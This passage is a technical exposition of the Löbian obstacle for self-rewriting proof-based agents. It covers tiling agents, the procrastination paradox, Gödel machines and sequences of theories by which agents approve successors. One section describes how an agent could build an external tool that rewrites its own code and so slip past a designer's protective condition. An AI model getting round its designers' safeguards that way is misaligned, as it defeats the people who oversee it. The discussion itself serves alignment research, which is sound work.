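The rule must clearly distinguish internal changes from outside actions because its second condition would be a very poor test for outside actions. Writing 1 and 1 into the registers loses $1,000 but leaves the agent's code unchanged. The agent will still act only on proofs afterwards, so this action satisfies the second condition. If a designer misclassified it as an internal change, the agent could take the action despite the loss.

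Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object that many actions are not clearly internal or outside actions. For example, attaching a second processor changes how an agent thinks, but it also moves objects, uses electricity and costs money. If the designer calls this internal, nothing checks its outside effects. If the designer calls it an outside action, the agent must prove that it leads to OK, which requires trusting whatever the enlarged agent will prove. Counting it as both does not help, because the action must then pass both tests, and the proof that it leads to OK brings back the obstacle.

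Fallenstein and Soares raise two possibilities that would blur the line further. A self-improving system might eventually spread over many computers until no single part of it plays the role of "the agent", and outside forces might observe or interfere with its internal workings. Their model includes a probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down at the next step. This objection defeats the split rule for an agent that can rebuild its own hardware. It is much weaker when the agent is a program that runs inside a fixed interpreter and affects the world through one output channel. The designers can then list the internal changes, and the rule can work as long as nothing the program outputs can alter the interpreter.

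The other objection is that an agent can build an outside tool that rewrites the agent's own code. Building the tool counts as an outside action, so the agent has to prove only that building it leads to OK. For example, the agent could build a machine that writes 2 and 6 into the registers, locks them, and then replaces the agent's code with something else entirely. T can prove that G will hold, so the machine passes the first condition. The second condition never applies to the new code, although it would have blocked the same change if the agent had made it directly.

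How much this matters depends on why the designers included the second condition. If G covers everything they care about, the tool does no harm, because the agent had to prove that G would come about. But if they meant the condition to protect the agent's code, perhaps because they were unsure they had stated G correctly, the agent can get around it with an action that the rule permits.

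## Agents that prove one plan better than another, including the Gödel machine

The agents in the register puzzle accept any action that leads to ∅ or G, without looking for the best one. This is premise 5. An agent *satisfices* if it accepts any option that meets a fixed standard. It *maximizes* if it acts only after proving that no available option is better. It *meliorizes* if it starts with some plan and switches only after proving that another plan is better. Maximizing and meliorizing drop premise 5 but still require proof.

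### Good enough, best or better

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the weakness of satisficing with an agent that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 2 × 10¹⁵. The agent could carry out a plan worth 10¹⁶, but it may instead choose a gamble with a 30% chance of carrying out that plan, a 60% chance of getting nothing and a 10% chance of ending up at −10¹⁶. The gamble's expected utility is 0.3 × 10¹⁶ − 0.1 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁵, which just meets the threshold. The sure plan is worth five times as much, but the rule does not favour it. Raising the threshold to 10¹⁶ would exclude the gamble, but the designers would need to know beforehand how much the agent can achieve, because if they set the threshold at 2 × 10¹⁶, the agent would reject both options.

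A maximizer would refuse the gamble, but it has far more to prove, because it must compare its choice with every alternative. A single alternative it cannot evaluate will stop it. This is a particular problem for an agent that builds successors, because its alternatives include every other successor it could build, and some of these may be cleverer than the agent.

A meliorizer needs only one comparison, but the result depends on the plan it starts with. It will refuse the gamble if its current plan is worth 10¹⁶, but may accept it if its current plan is to do nothing, since the gamble is then an improvement. If the current plan is "keep looking for improvements", the agent must also work out what its own future search is worth.

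### A suggester, a checker and a fallback

The agent that Fallenstein and Soares designed compares each proposed action with its fallback policy. It makes one observation o and takes one action a, each from a finite list. The action includes the state in which the agent leaves its own code. A function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility of action a after observation o, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent needs only a definition of this function in the language of set theory, so that it can prove things about the function without having to calculate it.

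Write F(o) for the fallback action after observation o. The agent then works as follows:

1. A program called the suggester reads o. It returns either an error or an action a together with a proof in the theory T.
2. A checker tests whether the proof is valid and ends with the *target theorem*, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, F(o)).
3. If the proof passes, the agent does a. Otherwise it does F(o).

As in the 2013 design, the designers need to trust only the checker. The target theorem allows ties, so the agent is slightly more lenient than a strict meliorizer.

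### Where the soundness schema returns

Suppose the action a installs a successor of the same design, with a new suggester, a new fallback F′ and a checker for proofs in a theory T′. Let π′(o′) be whatever the successor does after observing o′, and EU′ the expected utility at that point. P′(o′) is the probability of observing o′. P′(∗) is the probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down first, in which case the result is worth EU′∗. To approve the successor, the parent needs T to prove three things:

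(1) EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + the sum over all o′ of P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

(2) P′(∗) · EU′∗ + the sum over all o′ of P′(o′) · EU′(o′, F′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, F(o))

(3) For every o′: EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, F′(o′))

Line 1 gives the value of installing the successor. Line 2 requires that, even if the successor always used its fallback, the result would be no worse than the parent's own fallback. Line 3 states that the successor's actual behavior is at least as good as its fallback. Replacing each of the successor's fallback terms in line 2 with the corresponding term from line 1 therefore cannot lower the total, and the target theorem follows.

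For example, suppose the boundary breaks down with probability 0.1, leaving a utility of 0. Otherwise, the successor makes one of two observations. The first has probability 0.5 and leaves it with a fallback worth 0.6, and the second has probability 0.4 and leaves it with a fallback worth 0.5. The expected utility is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the parent's fallback is also worth 0.5, line 2 holds. The parent does not know what the successor's suggester will find, but by line 3 whatever it finds cannot lower the expected utility below 0.5.

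Lines 1 and 2 are about the environment. Line 3 is about the successor's reasoning, and Fallenstein and Soares derive it in four more steps. Let φ(o′, a′) be the sentence "EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, F′(o′))", and let □′ mean "T′ proves".

(4) For every number n: □′φ(n) → φ(n), for every formula φ

(5) For every o′ and a′: □′φ(o′, a′) → φ(o′, a′)

(6) For every o′: either □′φ(o′, π′(o′)), or π′(o′) = F′(o′)

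(7) For every o′: EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, F′(o′))

Line 4 is the soundness schema of T′, in a form that covers all numbers. Line 5 applies it to observations and actions, which T can number because there are finitely many. The parent gets line 6 by reading the successor's code, which shows that either the checker accepted a proof or the successor used its fallback. In the first case, line 5 implies that the proved inequality is true, and in the second, the two sides are equal. Line 7 follows and is the same statement as line 3.

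So the parent again has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that the successor has proved it. If T′ is T, Löb's theorem blocks this inference, as it did in the register puzzle, even though the agent now compares utilities.

### Why satisficing is not the cause

The derivation is the same whatever condition C(b) the agent has to prove about an action b. The successor acts only on a proof of C(b), and the parent needs C(b) to be true for whichever b the successor chooses. T can prove "if T proves C(b), then C(b)" for every b only if it already proves C(b) for every b. The choice of rule only changes which false theorem T would have to prove. For a satisficer, it is that every available action is good enough. For the agent of Fallenstein and Soares, it is that every action is at least as good as the fallback. For a maximizer, it is that every action is the best, which would make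 them all equally good.

Comparing actions with a fallback arguably doesn't drop premise 5, because the agent still accepts any action that meets a threshold, and only the threshold varies. A maximizer has no such threshold, but it needs the same step if it relies on its successor's proofs that an action is the best.

The obstacle disappears in environments where even wrong actions count as OK. For example, if writing a wrong pair of numbers in the registers carried no penalty and counted as harmless, T could prove directly that every action is OK. The parent could then approve a successor without trusting its proofs, but it could also approve one that wrote numbers at random. A low standard avoids the obstacle only when it makes the successor's proofs unnecessary. Maximizers that do not use proofs also drop premise 3, so they are a separate case.

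### The agent that never presses the button

Giving an agent more trust in its successors can also go wrong. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button at some point, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step, running the same code.

The agent reasons that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that it can safely wait longer. It concludes that it will eventually press the button in both cases, so it can wait now. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*, which Yudkowsky described in 2013.

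The paradox fits the seven lines above. Pressing the button has utility 1 and is the fallback. Waiting is worth whatever the agent does at the next step:

EU(wait) = EU(what the agent does next).

If T could prove line 4 for itself, it would conclude that the agent's next action is worth at least as much as the fallback, which is 1. It would then prove EU(wait) ≥ EU(press), and the checker would let the agent wait. Since the agent does the same at every step, the equation becomes EU(wait) = EU(wait). Any number satisfies this equation, so it can't be used to show that waiting forever is worth nothing.

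A theory that proves line 4 for itself is inconsistent, so it proves everything, including that waiting is acceptable. But the informal argument requires only that the agent have enough trust in its later conclusions, not that the theory be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares report that versions of this argument caused trouble for two attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle.

The paradox can also arise without formal proofs. The forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers a chain of agents that consult a reflective oracle, an idealized device that gives probabilities for what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 that some agent from number i onwards presses the button. The probability for the agents after i would then also be below 1, so agent i would have a reason to press, and a press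 would be certain, contradicting the oracle. The oracle must therefore give probability 1 for every i, but it can do so consistently even if every agent leaves the button to the next.

An agent that uses ordinary set theory (ZFC) avoids the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. ZFC cannot prove line 4 for itself, so the argument for waiting does not give the suggester a valid proof, and the agent falls back on pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

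This protection depends on the fallback. If the fallback action were to wait, the agent would wait whenever it lacked a proof. The suggester could still propose pressing the button, and T could easily prove that pressing is at least as good as waiting, since no utility is higher than 1. But if the suggester returned only errors, the agent would never press. Fallenstein and Soares look for a better balance by using a different theory for each successor and a target theorem in which later rewards count for less.

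### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a program that can rewrite all of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. (The much later Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of proving them useful.) The program's initial code has two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, the designers' assumptions about the environment, and the initial code itself. A typical measure of utility is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

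The proof searcher looks for a program that would change the machine's code, together with a proof of a target theorem:

utility of running this program now > utility of leaving the code as it is.

When the machine finds such a pair, it runs the program, which may also replace the proof searcher. Amin's interpreter, by contrast, keeps a verifier that no change can alter.

Listing all proofs in order of length would take far too long, so the searcher runs programs that write proofs. The designers give each program a probability P, and in round i a program runs for at most 2ⁱ × P steps. A program with probability 1/8 gets one step in round 3 and 128 steps in round 10. If some program could find the proof in k steps, the search takes at most a constant times k steps, although the constant is large if the program's probability is small. The machine may later replace this search with a faster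 one, if it can prove that the change is worthwhile.

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", assuming that its axioms are consistent. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing the search and making any better rewrite that the search later finds, so a proof that switching now has higher utility takes those later rewrites into account. Schmidhuber argues that the machine will therefore not make a small improvement when waiting for a larger one would be better, because it could not then have proved the target theorem.

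The optimality is relative to what this machine would otherwise have found, so a much better program may exist that its search would never reach. The last step of the argument also generally needs more than consistency, because a consistent theory can prove false sentences, and a false target theorem would lead to a bad rewrite. Consistency is enough if the axioms describe the machine and its environment correctly and the comparison comes down to a finite calculation, because the theory could then refute any wrong answer. Otherwise the theory's claims about utility have to be true.

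The theorem also does not show that the machine will ever rewrite itself. It applies only once the machine has proved a target theorem, and Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine will have trouble proving one.

### Two unknowns in one comparison

In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, a Gödel machine is a suggester and checker whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. To prove the target theorem, it must establish how well the new program will do and how well the old one would have done, and the Löbian obstacle affects both.

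Suppose the new program is another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. It will make further rewrites based on proofs it has yet to find, and the present machine has to show that these rewrites will be good. This requires the soundness schema for its own theory. The machine could approve successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

Suppose instead that the new program is simple and the machine can prove that it will earn 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The machine still has to show that its present code would earn less. If its theory were inconsistent, the present code might accept a faulty proof in favour of any program, and by luck that program could earn 1. A sensible outsider would ignore this possibility, but the machine cannot prove its own theory consistent, so it cannot rule the possibility out or show that the new program is strictly better.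 An agent whose fallback is to do nothing does not have this second problem, because the value of doing nothing does not depend on later proofs.

Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem that replaces > with ≥, so a rewrite only has to be no worse than leaving the code alone. This helps if the new program provably earns the highest possible reward, since even a lucky mistake could not beat it, but it does not help with the program that earns 0.9.

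Some rewrites avoid both problems. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial program begins with a long set-up phase, while the highest reward comes from repeatedly pressing a lever. The machine can prove that it should stop the set-up and start pressing. The proof relies on knowing what the lever-pressing program will do, that the set-up phase earns nothing, and that no later rewrite could earn more than pressing the lever. But this machine may delete its proof searcher, since it has nothing left to improve.

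### What Schmidhuber's paper offers in reply

The fifth version of Schmidhuber's paper dates from 2006, eight years before this argument, so it contains no direct reply. However, some of its answers to common questions are relevant to the dispute.

Once the first rewrite has replaced the proof searcher, later rewrites could do damage. To prevent this, Schmidhuber has the machine make the first rewrite only after proving that it is useful for all the rewrites that follow from it, so one proof covers every later level of self-improvement. This keeps out harmful rewrites if the theory is sound, but it also makes the proof hard to get. If the later rewrites will depend on proofs that the machine has not yet seen, the first proof has to establish that all of those proofs can be trusted.

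The machine's theory can neither prove nor refute some statements. Schmidhuber says that the machine ignores any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and that people could not do much better in such cases. The Löbian case is different, because people who believe the theory is sound can approve a successor that the machine cannot.

How serious this is depends on which rewrites matter. Schmidhuber describes environments that make every target theorem unprovable as pathological, and expects that in many cases the machine will keep its proof searcher and speed up parts of it. One easy proof would show that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the searcher is worth the short time the change takes. Yet with a faster searcher, the machine also acts on its proofs sooner, which helps only if those proofs lead to good rewrites. Unless the machine can predict what the search will find, it needs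 to trust its own theory even for this modest improvement.

Schmidhuber also suggests that probabilities avoid some problems with consistency. If the machine has proved that an event has probability 0.9 and the event does not happen, this surprise in the environment does not contradict the axioms. But the machine still rewrites itself only after proving a theorem about expected utility, so the obstacle remains.

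## A different theory for each successor

Under each of these action rules, the parent cannot approve its successor because the successor's proofs are in the parent's own theory. A stronger theory can prove the soundness schema of a weaker one, so the obvious remedy is to drop premise 2 and give the successor a weaker theory. Let level 0 be Peano arithmetic, and let each higher level add the soundness schema of the level below to that level. A parent at level 7 can then approve a successor at level 6, which can approve one at level 5.

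After seven rewrites the agent is at level 0 and cannot justify another rewrite in this way. Fallenstein and Soares, who start their stack from ZFC, do not find this "particularly satisfactory". The agent can also prove fewer theorems after each rewrite. For example, level 1 can prove Goodstein's theorem, which states that certain sequences of numbers always reach zero, even after growing enormously. Peano arithmetic, the theory at level 0, cannot prove it, so the agent loses this theorem in the last rewrite.

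Starting at an infinite level does not help, because the successor of an agent at the first infinite level must use some finite level, perhaps the millionth, and each later successor must use a lower one. The agents also cannot cycle through the same theories. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) points out that if T proves that U is consistent and U proves that T is consistent, then T can combine the two proofs to prove its own consistency. An endless line of successors therefore needs an infinite sequence of theories without repeats.

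### The naive endless sequence

Suppose the numbers go up instead of down, so that there is no last level. The parent uses T₀, its successor uses T₁, and so on. Write □ₙφ for "Tₙ proves φ". Each theory Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and, for every sentence φ, the axiom

□ₙ₊₁φ → φ.

This definition is legitimate, although it looks circular because the axioms of each theory mention the next theory. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein. The proof uses the diagonal lemma to show that some sequence of theories fits the definition, and Löb's theorem to show that any two such sequences have the same theorems at every level.

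Unfortunately, the theories are all inconsistent. T₁ is related to T₂ exactly as T₀ is related to T₁, so it should be possible to turn a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁ by raising every level number by one. Stiennon's result makes this idea exact. Remove T₀ from the sequence and renumber the rest. The shortened sequence fits the same definition, so it has the same theorems at every level as the original. In particular, T₁ proves everything that T₀ proves, and Peano arithmetic can establish this. So T₀ proves each of these lines, for every φ:

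1. □₀φ → □₁φ, by copying the proof to the next level.
2. □₁φ → φ, which is an axiom of T₀.
3. □₀φ → φ, from lines 1 and 2.

Line 3 is T₀'s own soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T₀ then proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. The same argument works at all the other levels.

Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay proved a more general version of this problem. They showed that no program can list an endless sequence of consistent theories if basic arithmetic can prove that each theory proves the next one consistent. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) gives a new proof of this result. However, there are sequences in which each theory does prove the next one consistent, but basic arithmetic cannot prove that they all do. A repair should therefore let each theory prove the next one consistent, but make it impossible for the theories themselves to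 prove that this continues forever.

### Herreshoff's condition

Herreshoff found such a repair, which appears in the 2013 paper. It attaches a condition to each axiom. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". ZF is ordinary set theory without the axiom of choice, and it is consistent exactly when ZFC is. The theory Tₙ now consists of Peano arithmetic and, for every φ, the axiom

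ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ).

If ZF is consistent, as mathematicians generally assume, ψ(n) is true for every n. Any particular case is a matter of calculation. T₀ can decode the number 0, confirm that it is not a proof of a contradiction, and so remove the condition from its axioms. It then proves the soundness schema of T₁. In the register puzzle, line 2 becomes

□₁(b → OK) → (b → OK),

and T₀ proves it for every action b. The parent can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, without end. The agents can be identical except for the number of the theory.

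The copying argument no longer works. If we remove T₀ and renumber, the conditions on the remaining theories are ψ(1), ψ(2), ψ(3), …, but the definition requires ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), …. Peano arithmetic can check any one of these conditions, but proving that the two sequences agree at every level would require "for every n, ψ(n)", which is Con(ZF), the statement that ZF is consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove Con(ZF), because ZF proves every theorem of Peano arithmetic and would then prove its own consistency.

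### Following the first bad line

The failure of one argument for inconsistency does not show that the theories are consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prove that they are, using an extension of Peano arithmetic that can express the truth of arithmetical sentences. ZF can define this kind of truth, so the same reasoning works in ZF.

Suppose T₀ is inconsistent. It then has a proof of 0 = 1.

1. The last line of the proof is false, so there is a first false line.
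2. That line is not an axiom of Peano arithmetic, since those are true. It does not follow from earlier lines by a rule either, since the earlier lines are true and the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood.
3. So it is one of the added axioms, ψ(0) → (□₁φ → φ). This can be false only if ψ(0) is true, T₁ proves φ, and φ is false.
4. T₁'s proof of φ also ends in a falsehood, so it has a first false line too. By the same reasoning, ψ(1) is true and T₂ proves a falsehood.
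5. By induction, ψ(n) is true for every n, so ZF is consistent.

ZF therefore proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove that too, by verifying T₀'s proof of 0 = 1, and so would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF can do this only if it is inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. T₁ is then also consistent, because T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent and would also prove the opposite if T₁ were inconsistent. The same argument applies to each later theory.

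The same conditional has a shorter proof, which Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* uses for a related sequence. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The condition on Tₙ fails, so its added axioms add nothing and Tₙ amounts to Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ then amounts to Peano arithmetic plus its soundness schema, and T₀ is level n of the finite stack. ZF proves that every level of that stack is consistent.

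### The belief that the line will end

The price of the repair is that T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. The derivation brings back the naive sequence:

1. Add Con(ZF) as an axiom to every theory in Herreshoff's sequence.
2. Each enlarged theory can now remove its condition, and basic arithmetic can prove that this happens at every level.
3. Each enlarged theory also proves the soundness schema of the next enlarged theory. If T₁ with the new axiom proves φ, then T₁ alone proves "if Con(ZF), then φ". T₀ can infer that this conditional is true, and with the new axiom it gets φ.
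4. The enlarged theories therefore form the naive sequence with one extra axiom, and the copying argument makes them all inconsistent.
5. Since T₀ contradicts Con(ZF), it proves ¬Con(ZF). So does every other theory in the sequence.

If ZF is consistent, this theorem is false, and so is one of T₀'s axioms. Let φ be ¬Con(ZF). T₁ proves φ, but φ is false, so the axiom ψ(0) → (□₁φ → φ) is false. The bad lines in the consistency proof therefore exist, but they never lead to a contradiction.

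T₀ proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and every other instance, but it also proves that some instance fails. An agent that reasons in T₀ therefore believes that at some level the condition will fail and its descendant will be left with plain Peano arithmetic, unable to approve a successor of the same design. The agent cannot say which level this will be, because for any specific level it can prove that the condition still holds there.

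This belief is harmless in the register puzzle, because a consistent theory cannot get a finite calculation wrong. It matters when the goal has no deadline, as in the procrastination paradox, where each agent can press the button or leave the job to its successor. T₀ proves that the successor will act only on a proof in T₁ that its action achieves the goal, and that the successor can always find such a proof for pressing. Since T₀ also proves the soundness schema of T₁, it proves that leaving the job to the successor achieves the goal. Every later agent can reason the same way, so the design permits all of them to wait forever.

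So the paradox can arise even in a consistent theory. Waiting is reasonable from the first agent's point of view, because it believes that the line will end and that the last agent, with no successor it can rely on, would have to press the button.

### Could a better condition avoid the false belief?

For any condition ψ, adding "for every n, ψ(n)" to all the theories turns them into the naive sequence, so T₀ proves that ψ(n) fails for some n. If ψ(n) in fact holds for every n, T₀ has proved a falsehood.

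A theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh shows that other kinds of repair have the same problem. A Π₃ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, P(x, y, z)", where P is a property that a computer can check. By the theorem, no program can list an endless sequence of theories in which each proves that all Π₃ theorems of the next are true, unless the first theory has a false Π₃ theorem. Each theory in Herreshoff's sequence proves the full soundness schema of the next, which includes soundness for Π₃ sentences.

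Their proof also works by removing the first theory. Let D be the statement that a sequence of the forbidden kind exists, with a first theory whose Π₃ theorems are all true. We reason in arithmetic plus D. If we drop the first theory, each remaining theory still proves that the next one's Π₃ theorems are true. This fact has a simpler form, "for every x there is a y", so the first theory could refute it only by proving a false Π₃ sentence. The first theory is therefore consistent with this fact. Since the first theory also proves that the second theory's Π₃ theorems are true, the first theory and the fact together imply D. Arithmetic plus D therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and D is false.

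Łełyk and Walsh construct endless sequences that avoid these falsehoods, but the definitions involve conditions that no program can check, so the sequences are of little use to a parent that has to identify its successor's theory by reading code. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, describes a general pattern in which endless sequences of this kind either are complicated to define or contain unsound theories. An agent can still avoid the false belief by requiring less than the full soundness schema, as in Fallenstein's sequence for a restricted class of goals.

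### What the construction achieves

Herreshoff's sequence provides indefinite tiling, the first of the four things Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want from a solution. Each theory proves a little less than the one before, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, while Tₙ₊₁ does not prove its own consistency. But every theory in the sequence is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, and each can prove the soundness schema of the next.

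The demand for coherent belief in general statements is met only across levels. If T₀ proves that T₁ can prove A(n) for every number n, then T₀ also proves that A(n) holds for every n. This does not always work when the proofs are in T₀ itself, as Weaver's result implies. For ψ, T₀ proves every instance but refutes the general statement, which is hard to call coherent.

Self-trust is also limited to the next level. An agent can rely on what it will have proved by tomorrow if tomorrow's version uses T₁, but it cannot act on A knowing only that T₀ proves A.

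The same restriction makes outside systems awkward to use. An agent that uses T₀ cannot rely on unseen proofs from an identical machine next to it, though it could if the machine used T₁. Its descendants cannot rely on unseen proofs from their ancestors either. If T₁ proved the soundness schema of T₀, each theory would prove the other's, forming a circle that Gödel's theorem forbids. A successor that inherits a list of its parent's theorems would therefore have to recheck the proofs before acting on them.

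Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that the construction does not describe a reasonable state of mind. They seem right, since the agent has found no contradiction in ZF and can verify of any particular number that it does not code one. Its only reason to believe that a contradiction exists is that its design would otherwise fail. Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, had studied a similar sequence 25 years earlier and called its theories "thoroughly ungrounded". Each theory assumes that the next is sound, and no theory at the bottom supports the rest. For an agent, this means that every approval in the line is valid by the standards of its own theory but rests on axioms that include a falsehood. The construction is still a counterexample to the idea that Löb's theorem rules out an endless line of approvals between agents that use ordinary formal theories.

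## Goals with a time limit and goals that say nothing bad happens

Herreshoff's theories contain falsehoods because each one implies that every theorem of the next is true. But a parent needs to rely only on its successor's theorems about which actions achieve the goal. If the goal has a simple enough form, knowing that the successor's theory is consistent is enough.

### When consistency is enough

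A Π1 sentence has the form "for every number n, a property that a computer can check holds of n". Let the goal G be "for every time t, the world is still intact at t", and suppose a computer could check this for any given t. If the successor's theory T′ proves G, the parent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose G is false. Then there is a time t at which the world is no longer intact.
2. A calculation confirms this for that particular t. T′ can carry out the calculation, so T′ proves ¬G.
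3. T′ also proves G, so T′ is inconsistent.
4. Therefore, if T′ is consistent, G is true.

The same argument works for b → G if a computer can check whether the agent does b. The parent can therefore replace line 2 of its derivation, which needed the soundness schema, with the single sentence Con(T′). (Doing nothing is assumed to leave the world intact, so the null outcome needs no separate treatment.)

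This does not help if the parent and successor use the same theory T, because T cannot prove Con(T). But a simple goal makes it much easier to give each successor a different theory.

Fallenstein worked out such a sequence with Paul Christiano in 2013. The theory Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and one extra axiom,

ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁),

where ψ(n) now means "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". Herreshoff's version had the whole soundness schema of Tₙ₊₁ in place of Con(Tₙ₊₁). As before, Tₙ can verify ψ(n) by calculation and remove the condition, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, so are all these theories. Each extra axiom is then true, and since the other axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, the theories prove only truths.

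The argument that gave Herreshoff's T₀ its false theorem fails for Fallenstein's T₀. The argument requires inferring, from a proof in T₁, that "if ZF is consistent, then 0 = 1" is true. That sentence is equivalent to "ZF is inconsistent", which asserts that a proof of a contradiction exists. It is not a Π1 sentence, so trusting T₁ to be consistent is not enough to infer it. An agent that uses Fallenstein's T₀ does not believe that the line of successors will end, but it also can't prove that the line will continue forever.

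Agents that use these theories one after another can thus approve successors without end, as Herreshoff's could, but without any false beliefs. Łełyk and Walsh credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with the theorem that such sequences exist, which answered a question from the logician Haim Gaifman. Fallenstein connected one such sequence to agents and their goals.

The construction also works without set theory if ψ(n) means "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T₀". If T₀ were inconsistent under this definition, it would be equivalent to one of the theories in a finite stack that starts with Peano arithmetic and adds, at each level, the statement that the level below is consistent. Anyone who accepts that every level of that stack is consistent must therefore accept the whole endless sequence.

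As in Herreshoff's sequence, each successor proves slightly less than its parent, but Fallenstein shows that the theories' strength, by one measure, eventually stops falling. Logicians measure a theory's strength with an ordinal, a kind of number that continues the counting numbers past infinity. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point onwards all the theories have the same one. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the ordinal of Peano arithmetic. Even the first agent cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, and neither can its successors, because adding true Π1 sentences to Peano arithmetic is never enough to prove it.

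### Goals that do not fit

"The agent eventually presses the button" is not a Π1 sentence. If it is false, no calculation will show this, because at every moment the agent might still press the button later. A consistent theory can therefore prove the sentence even though it is false, so a parent that knows only that its successor's theory is consistent cannot rely on the proof. A deadline removes this difficulty because, if the world is computable, a finite calculation can determine whether "the agent presses the button within a year" is true.

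Some sequences of theories support more trust than Fallenstein's. Łełyk and Walsh cite an earlier construction, over a fragment of Peano arithmetic, in which each theory proves that the next is 1-consistent. A theory is 1-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π1 sentence, or equivalently if all its theorems of the form "for every x there is a y such that P(x, y)" are true, where a computer can check P. The button goal is a simple case of this form. A line of agents using these theories would eventually press the button, though perhaps only after a very long time. The first agent would wait only after proving that waiting leads to a press, and its theory has no false theorems of this kind.

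Neither a breakdown nor a long run without one settles whether the goal "from some time on, no machine in the factory ever breaks down" is true. Trust in all sentences of this form is equivalent to trust in Π₃ sentences. No program-listed sequence of theories can pass that trust down forever, unless its first theory proves false sentences of the same kind. So using a different theory for each successor works well for goals about avoiding something and can be made to work for goals about eventually achieving something, but it fails for goals only slightly more complex than these.

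### Rewards that count for less later on

Most designers would want an agent to do more than avoid disaster. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of total rewards can also be put in Π1 form. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount factor γₜ determines how much the reward at step t counts. The discount factors have a finite sum c. To take an action a, the agent must prove that a yields at least as much total discounted reward as the fallback.

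Both totals are infinite sums, but the agent can compare them using finite ones. Let A(M) be the discounted reward from a up to step M, and B(N) the discounted reward from the fallback up to step N. Let R(M) be the sum of all the discount factors after step M. The target theorem is equivalent to

for all M and N: A(M) + R(M) ≥ B(N).

A(M) + R(M) is the total action a would earn if every reward after step M were 1, so it is never below the true total, and it approaches that total as M grows. B(N) leaves out all rewards after step N, so it is never too high. If a is worse than the fallback, the inequality fails for some pair M and N. A program can check any given pair because R(M) is c minus the sum of the discount factors through step M.

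Suppose the discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step from the moment it presses the button. Pressing at once, which is the fallback, is worth 1. Pressing one step late is worth 1/2, and never pressing is worth 0. If the agent waits, the first step earns nothing, so the total can be at most 1/2. The fallback earns 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 in the first two steps. This refutes the claim that waiting is as good as pressing, so an agent with a consistent theory will press the button.

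The agent no longer procrastinates, but only because its goal has changed. The original goal did not depend on when the agent pressed the button, whereas under the new one every delay lowers its utility. The earlier version of this agent also needed only a definition of expected utility, but now the expected rewards, the discount factors and their sum c must all be rational numbers that a program can calculate. Fallenstein and Soares state that, under these conditions, an agent with theory Tₙ can approve a successor with theory Tₙ₊₁ much as in their original argument, which would allow any number of rewrites.

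### Safe for κ more steps

Fallenstein also found a way to let parent and successor keep the same theory. It is called *parametric polymorphism*, after the programming term for code that works unchanged for many kinds of input. (Weaver uses a whole series of similar constants, κᵢ, for another purpose.) Add to the language of arithmetic a constant κ, which stands for some unspecified whole number. Let K be Peano arithmetic in this larger language together with, for every sentence φ(κ), the axiom

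κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

Here □ means "K proves", and φ(κ − 1) is the sentence φ(κ) with κ − 1 in place of κ. For example, if K proves that something holds for κ steps, an agent can conclude in K that it holds for κ − 1 steps, provided κ is not 0. Like the soundness schema, the axiom also has a form that covers all actions b at once.

K's axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on that number:

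- If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the added axioms are true automatically.
- Suppose the axioms are true when κ is n. Then all of K's theorems are true when κ is n, because the rules of proof never lead from truths to a falsehood. Now let κ be n + 1. The axiom states that if K proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, and we have just seen that this is so.

K is therefore consistent. Löb's theorem does not lead to a contradiction because K proves "□φ → φ" only on the condition that κ > 0, and K never proves that condition, which would be false if κ were 0.

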